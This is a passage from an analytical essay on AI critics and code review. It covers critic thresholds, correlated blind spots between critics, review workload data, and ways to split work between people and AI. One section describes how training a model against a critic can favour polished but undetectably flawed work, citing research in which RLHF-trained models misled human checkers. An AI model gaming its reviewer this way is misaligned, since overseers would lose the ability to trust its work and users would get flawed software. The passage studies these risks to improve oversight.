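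Gandhi and colleagues also found that critics can help without writing the patch. They trained critics with four and eight billion parameters to comment every few steps on a coding agent's work, without suggesting code. The critics raised the repair rates of six larger agents by 5.6 to 16 percentage points. Part of the gain came from better work habits. One agent submitted a patch within its limits in only 36% of tasks without a critic and in 83% with one, so it may mostly have needed a reminder to submit. But GPT-OSS-120B already submitted patches in 95% of tasks, and a four-billion-parameter critic still raised its repair rate from 20% to 35%. With the critic, the agent's patches also touched a correct file more often, 76% of the time instead of 57%. The study did not test whether such small models could have repaired the bugs themselves, though that seems unlikely for many of the bugs.

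Repair would be scored more fairly if the critic could not supply code and the repairs that followed its critique were compared with those that followed a bare "something is wrong, try again". The difference would show what the critique itself contributed. That would still measure how useful a critic is to an author, and a supervisor may need something else.

### Advising, blocking and training

What a critic owes its reader depends on what happens next. In the formula that OpenAI's engineers use for the value of a report, let *S* be the cost a correct report saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging the formula shows that a report is worth making if its chance of being correct is greater than

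(*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

With the earlier figures of 60 minutes saved, ten minutes to check and five lost to a false alarm, the threshold is 23%. For a release where a real flaw would cause 100 hours of emergency work and a false alarm would delay everyone by an hour, the threshold drops to about 1.2%. A critic should therefore report some suspicions before a release that it should withhold in everyday review. At such low odds, someone should check the report before stopping the release, and a demonstration makes that check much quicker.

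Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall from its AI code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. The reviewer found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole project and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Programmers changed their code in response to 53% of its comments. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

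OpenAI made the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses to train models to write code, prioritizing catching as many errors as possible. Nobody reads the output of these checks, so false alarms don't waste anyone's attention. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one critic for both jobs, because a model trained to pass an over-sensitive check could become so cautious or formulaic that people find its work frustrating.

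When a critic ranks answers for training, wrong approvals are usually worse than wrong rejections, because they teach the model that flawed work is acceptable, while a wrongly rejected answer mostly just goes unrewarded. The critic only needs to give a score, but researchers can't tell from a score whether it noticed a real flaw or merely disliked the style. It therefore makes sense to have the critic locate flaws during training as well, at least in a sample that people can check.

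### Two critics with the same blind spots

If one critic misses too much, the obvious remedy is to add another and accept work only if both approve. Suppose each rejects 80% of flawed work and 10% of sound work, and 20% of submissions are flawed. If their mistakes are independent, the second critic is a great help. If they miss the same flaws, it does nothing useful:

| Gate | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | Flawed share of accepted work |
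|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| One critic | 80% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Two critics with independent mistakes | 96% | 19% | 1.2% |
| Two critics, but the second catches only 5% of what the first missed | 81% | 19% | 5.5% |

The last gate is slightly worse than a single critic. The second critic catches hardly any more flaws, but its false alarms remove more sound work. A second critic improves the accepted work only if, among the work the first critic passed, it rejects a larger share of the flawed work than of the sound work. Here it would have to catch more than 10% of the flaws that the first critic missed.

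The 5% in the last row comes from PROBE, where other models found that share of the bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna always missed. Searching a whole project is different from judging a submission, so the table isn't a forecast, but treating critics' mistakes as independent could be badly misleading. A different kind of check, such as a fuzzer, may add more than another model that reads the same code.

The overlap could be even greater when a model reviews its own work. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues compared its reviews of AI-written and human-written code. Authors made a change after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by AI, compared with 53% on those written by humans. When the reviewer had less time to think, its recall also fell faster on AI-written code. Trębacz and colleagues still conclude that the reviewer has remained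 similarly effective on both.

Neither comparison would reveal a blind spot that the author and the reviewer share. People can act only on comments the reviewer makes. The recall test used problems that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so it could not include a flaw that both reviewers overlook. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean, direct way to measure whether the model has learned to avoid its own checks.

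### Training against a critic

The gate formula assumes recall is fixed, but training an author to satisfy a critic can change recall. Suppose an AI model can approach a hard task in two ways. A straightforward attempt is sound 30% of the time, and when it isn't, the critic catches the flaw 80% of the time. A polished attempt always has a flaw of a kind the critic can't detect. When work has no flaw the critic can detect, the critic still rejects it 10% of the time. The critic therefore accepts 41% of the straightforward attempts (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) and 90% of the polished ones.

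Training that rewards acceptance will therefore favour the polished approach, even though it never produces sound work. The model doesn't need to intend deception, because training makes whatever gets accepted more common. The critic's approval rate more than doubles, which looks like progress, but the share of flawed work it rejects falls from 80% to 10%. A test on flaws collected before the training would still show 80%.

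Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that something like this can happen with human judges. They had noticed that people checking programs usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they trained a small model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests available. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

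After the training, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14 percentage points, although hardly any more of the programs were correct. The students approved 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change. But the model's wrong programs often passed all of those tests, and were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In a second task, where the model answered questions about long texts, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65%.

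The models in that experiment are now very old, and rewarding a program for passing two easy tests makes it likely to fail the hard ones. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, and an AI critic with blind spots would also give a flawed reward.

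Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. Testing critics only on planted bugs may therefore be misleading, because the flaws that survive training may be of a different kind.

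Later work has not settled how serious the problem is for modern critics. Elasky and colleagues found that a good critic makes a judge approve fewer wrong answers, which should make training safer. But they did not train an author model on the judge's decisions, so they don't know whether the advantage would last through training. OpenAI's comparison of AI-written and human-written code is closer to practice, but it can't detect the flaws that matter most here.

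Training can also distort the critic. Because longer critiques tend to get higher ratings for thoroughness, McAleese and colleagues had people rate CriticGPT's invented bugs and trivial complaints separately. A critic rewarded for repairs may instead learn to write the patch itself.

Researchers who train an author against a critic need to keep measuring the critic's recall on the author's latest work. They also need another way to find flaws, such as tests kept out of training or a careful search by experts, because the critic can't report the ones it misses.

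## How people and AI can divide finding, judging and repairing

A careful search by people can catch flaws that a critic misses, but people don't have time to search everything that AI now writes. A team has to decide which part of the work most needs a person. Here are four ways to divide it:

| Arrangement | What the person does | Which errors get through | Where work piles up |
|---|---|---|---|
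| AI finds, people repair | Judges each report and writes the fix | Flaws the AI misses, and known flaws that nobody fixes | In the list of unfixed flaws |
| AI finds and repairs, people approve | Accepts or rejects finished changes | Plausible patches, and flaws the AI misses | In the queue for approval |
| People state the intention, AI checks against it | Writes down what the program should do | Mistakes and gaps in the statement, and violations the AI misses | At the start, and whenever the statement proves unclear |
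| People review first, AI second | Searches the whole change, then judges what the AI adds | Flaws that both miss | In the human search |

### AI finds and people repair

This arrangement helps catch false alarms, because somebody who tries to fix a flaw that isn't there will often notice. Its weakness is that AI can report flaws much faster than people can fix them, and finding a flaw doesn't make users safer until somebody fixes it.

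Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, an essay on the economics of software security, measures the backlog by remediation coverage:

coverage = flaws fixed / flaws identified.

A flaw counts as identified once someone has confirmed it, checked that it isn't a duplicate and tied it to a particular release. It counts as fixed only if the released program no longer contains it, so a workaround that makes an attack harder doesn't count.

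High coverage doesn't necessarily mean safe software. Suppose a team has time to fix 60 flaws before a release and its tools find 80, so its coverage is 75%. If better tools find 300, coverage drops to 20%, even though the team still fixes 60 and can now choose the worst ones. A team could also raise its coverage by looking for fewer flaws. Sistany therefore wants teams to report coverage with what they scanned and how.

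No software maker publishes its coverage at release. The nearest figures come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches and concern flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in the systems they ran, down from 38% the year before. The share they had not touched rose from 12% to 16%. They don't seem to have slowed down, since the median time for the flaws they did close stayed at nine days, but they had 78% more cases to deal with.

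These figures cover installing patches, not writing them, and they don't show that AI caused the increase. They do show that a backlog can grow even when attackers are already using the flaws, which ought to be the strongest reason to fix them. There is much less pressure to fix a flaw that only its finder knows about.

The flaws left unfixed probably tend to be those whose repair affects many parts of a system, such as two services that trust each other when they shouldn't. Sistany argues that these flaws accumulate because teams make the easier fixes first. The oversight claim is most plausible for these flaws, but in this arrangement they are also the most likely to stay in the program after a critic has reported them.

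Automatic repair may shorten the backlog less than people might hope. Sistany argues from experience that much of the cost of a fix comes from working out what else it affects, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to upgrade, but knows of no published breakdown of costs that would settle the question.

Suppose an AI audit finds a serious flaw in a programming language that many websites use, and the language's maintainers release an emergency fix within days. Every affected website still has to install the fix. A site that limits access until then gains some time, but its flaw remains unfixed under Sistany's counting rule.

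If such a flaw leaked early, attackers could use it before anyone had the fix. A long backlog makes leaks more damaging. Sistany argues that a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is worth more to an attacker than the program's source code, because the flaws have already been found.

### AI finds and repairs while people approve

If AI also writes the fixes, the person only has to accept or reject them. Kamalı and colleagues propose a version of this in which specialised agents handle most of a review and people decide at a few fixed points. But no single example can prove that a fix works, so the typical error is a fix that looks right but doesn't work. Under the gate formula, a person who approves every fix adds nothing.

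When AI agents open pull requests in open-source projects, people often leave no record of reviewing them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests in popular projects, using the collection from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which runs up to August 2025. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI, so 84% had no recorded human review.

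In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans', so the 84% doesn't show that people neglect AI's work in particular. Somebody may also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with less than 2% on humans' pull requests. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much people are judging the code.

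More recent data suggest that people are writing fewer review comments per line of code, whether or not the code shows signs of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human review comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other pull requests.

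Fixes made after a merge give some idea of what reviewers let through. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific merged change within 30 days. They found one for 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests. In the same projects and over the same months, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39. The agent that made the original change opened 70% of the fixes to agents' changes, and people opened 27%. People opened 89% of the fixes to people's changes.

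When agents' merged work gets repaired, the agents mostly do it themselves. These records don't show who found the flaw, and a user may have found it and told the agent to fix it. The agents also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Commit counts may help teams decide where to look for flaws. Within a project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits (saved steps) as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix later.

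The best evidence on human review capacity comes from a single company. In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

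The firm coped mainly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68% and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Because the number of pull requests had tripled, these percentages imply that people commented on more of them than before, but also that the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many changes without comment.

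*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also found no sign that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up. This may be partly because people still have to judge what the AI reports. In the study, 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

Reviewers say they want to be stricter with AI's work. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, published in October 2026, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests by humans and by AI, and 65% said they initially trusted the AI ones less. Their standards for approval also changed:

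| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often convinces me | 41% | 24% |
| Reasoning through all the critical cases myself is what most often convinces me | 29% | 55% |
| If I can't verify part of the change in time, I block it | 19% | 44% |
| If I can't verify part of the change in time, I approve it and note the doubt | 20% | 6% |

This distrust of tests makes sense, given how many plausible patches pass them. But reasoning through every critical case takes time, and the reviewers at He's company had less time for each change. The survey is also self-reported, whereas the company's records show what its reviewers did. Some of the silent approvals may have followed careful reading, but it seems unlikely that most reviewers doubled their output while raising their standards.

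### What a steady revert rate can hide

He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly dropped. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests as output doubled. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature.

This is good evidence against the fear that thinner review would release many changes so bad that teams had to revert them. It is much weaker evidence about missed flaws, because teams don't revert a change for a flaw they haven't noticed. Even when they notice one, they may prefer to write a small fix, especially when AI makes fixes easy. The measure also divides reverts by all current pull requests, so when output is growing quickly, reverts of last month's changes look rarer because there are more changes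 this month.

The revert rate can stay steady or fall while review gets worse. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 changes, human reviewers let through ten with obvious flaws and 40 with subtle ones, and that teams revert only the obvious ones. If an AI reviewer instead lets through five with obvious flaws and 60 with subtle ones, the revert rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, but the number of flawed changes that get through rises from 50 to 65. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because agents tend to report faults visible in a few lines, while maintainers more often fix cases that the program doesn't handle.

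One of the company's own figures could also support this. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The developers may have been clearing out old bugs now that fixing them took little effort, or they may have been fixing new bugs in AI-written code. He and colleagues had no access to the firm's bug reports and could not tell which. They acknowledge that counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects, and say they can't rule out a loss of quality.

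### People state the intention and AI checks against it

People could also spend their time at the start, writing down what the program should do, and leave AI to compare the code with that statement. AI reviewers often have to guess what people want, and a written statement could help with this where more computing power may not. When Rahman and colleagues asked why AI-written changes are harder to approve, the most common theme was the AI's lack of knowledge of the project and its constraints, which came up in 41% of the answers that called them harder.

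The file-path example shows how much a check can depend on the wording of the instruction, which was to refuse files outside `/safedir`. If the instruction had included the words "including files that a link inside the directory leads to", a checker could have tested for links and rejected both the original code and CriticGPT's suggested repair. Without those words, a checker might well accept any path that starts in the right directory, and so approve the flawed code.

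At its strictest, the statement is a formal specification and the check is a mathematical proof. Sistany sees an important advantage in deciding once, through a specification, to exclude a whole type of flaw. Teams otherwise have to choose repeatedly, and always under pressure, which known flaws to fix, and some of those choices will be wrong. But if the specification puts the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts in the wrong place, the proof will only show that the system meets a mistaken specification.

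When a proof fails shortly before a release, the team can also be tempted to weaken the specification until the proof passes instead of fixing the code, and this may look like ordinary engineering judgement. Sistany recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code. That brings back human review, though the specification is much shorter than the code.

The evidence for this arrangement is mostly argument so far. The arrangement suits new code best, because most existing software has no such statement and somebody would have to reconstruct one. It also can't help with requirements that people discover only when they use the result, as with Wentworth's badly angled screen.

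### People review first and AI second

The order in which people and AI review a change can also matter. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted problems. Some were bugs, but most were maintainability problems such as duplicated code. The developers did 24 reviews with no help, 24 with a review by GPT-4, and 24 with a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as an AI's work.

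| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems but found no more of the planted ones. The additional problems GPT-4 raised were mostly minor. Independent developers rated their severity 1.6 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems. One of the serious bugs GPT-4 missed made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

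GPT-4's review also drew people to the places it had flagged. Each reviewer commented on about as many lines as before, but they tended to choose the same ones, so together they covered less of the code. By contrast, in the earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, seeing a comment about one bug did not make reviewers miss other kinds of bug. A full review, unlike a single comment, may make people feel that someone has already searched the code.

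GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and people working alone found about 50%. If the two had searched independently, together they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.5). People who were given GPT-4's reviews found only 50%, so they added very little to those reviews. Some of the shortfall may come from problems that both find easily, but probably not all of it.

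The complete list bears on whether checking a located flaw is easier than finding it. Reviewers with the list reported twice as many of the planted problems as those who searched for themselves, but the time they took did not differ significantly. The improvement is hard to interpret because every item on the list was correct. Reviewers also kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 raised, whereas the contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments. Nobody tested whether the reviewers would have rejected a convincing false alarm.

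Tufano and colleagues recommend, but did not test, having people review first and see the AI's review only afterwards. This order should preserve the person's independent search, but it saves no time, and people may search less carefully if they know an AI will check after them. The experiment was also small, and current models find far more than GPT-4 did. Following a better AI review does less harm, but people are also more tempted to stop looking for themselves.

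Few teams could have people fully search every change when the number of changes is tripling. They could reserve full human searches for the riskiest changes and a random sample of the rest. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to track which code people no longer look at.

A random sample would also help a team estimate how many flaws it is missing. Suppose a person finds ten flaws in a set of changes, an AI finds twelve without seeing the person's list, and six are on both lists. The AI found 60% of the flaws the person found. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there were about 20 in total. Together they found 16, so they missed about four. The true number is higher if people and AI tend to overlook the same things. The estimate works only if the person searches before reading the AI's list, because otherwise they will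 repeat most of it.
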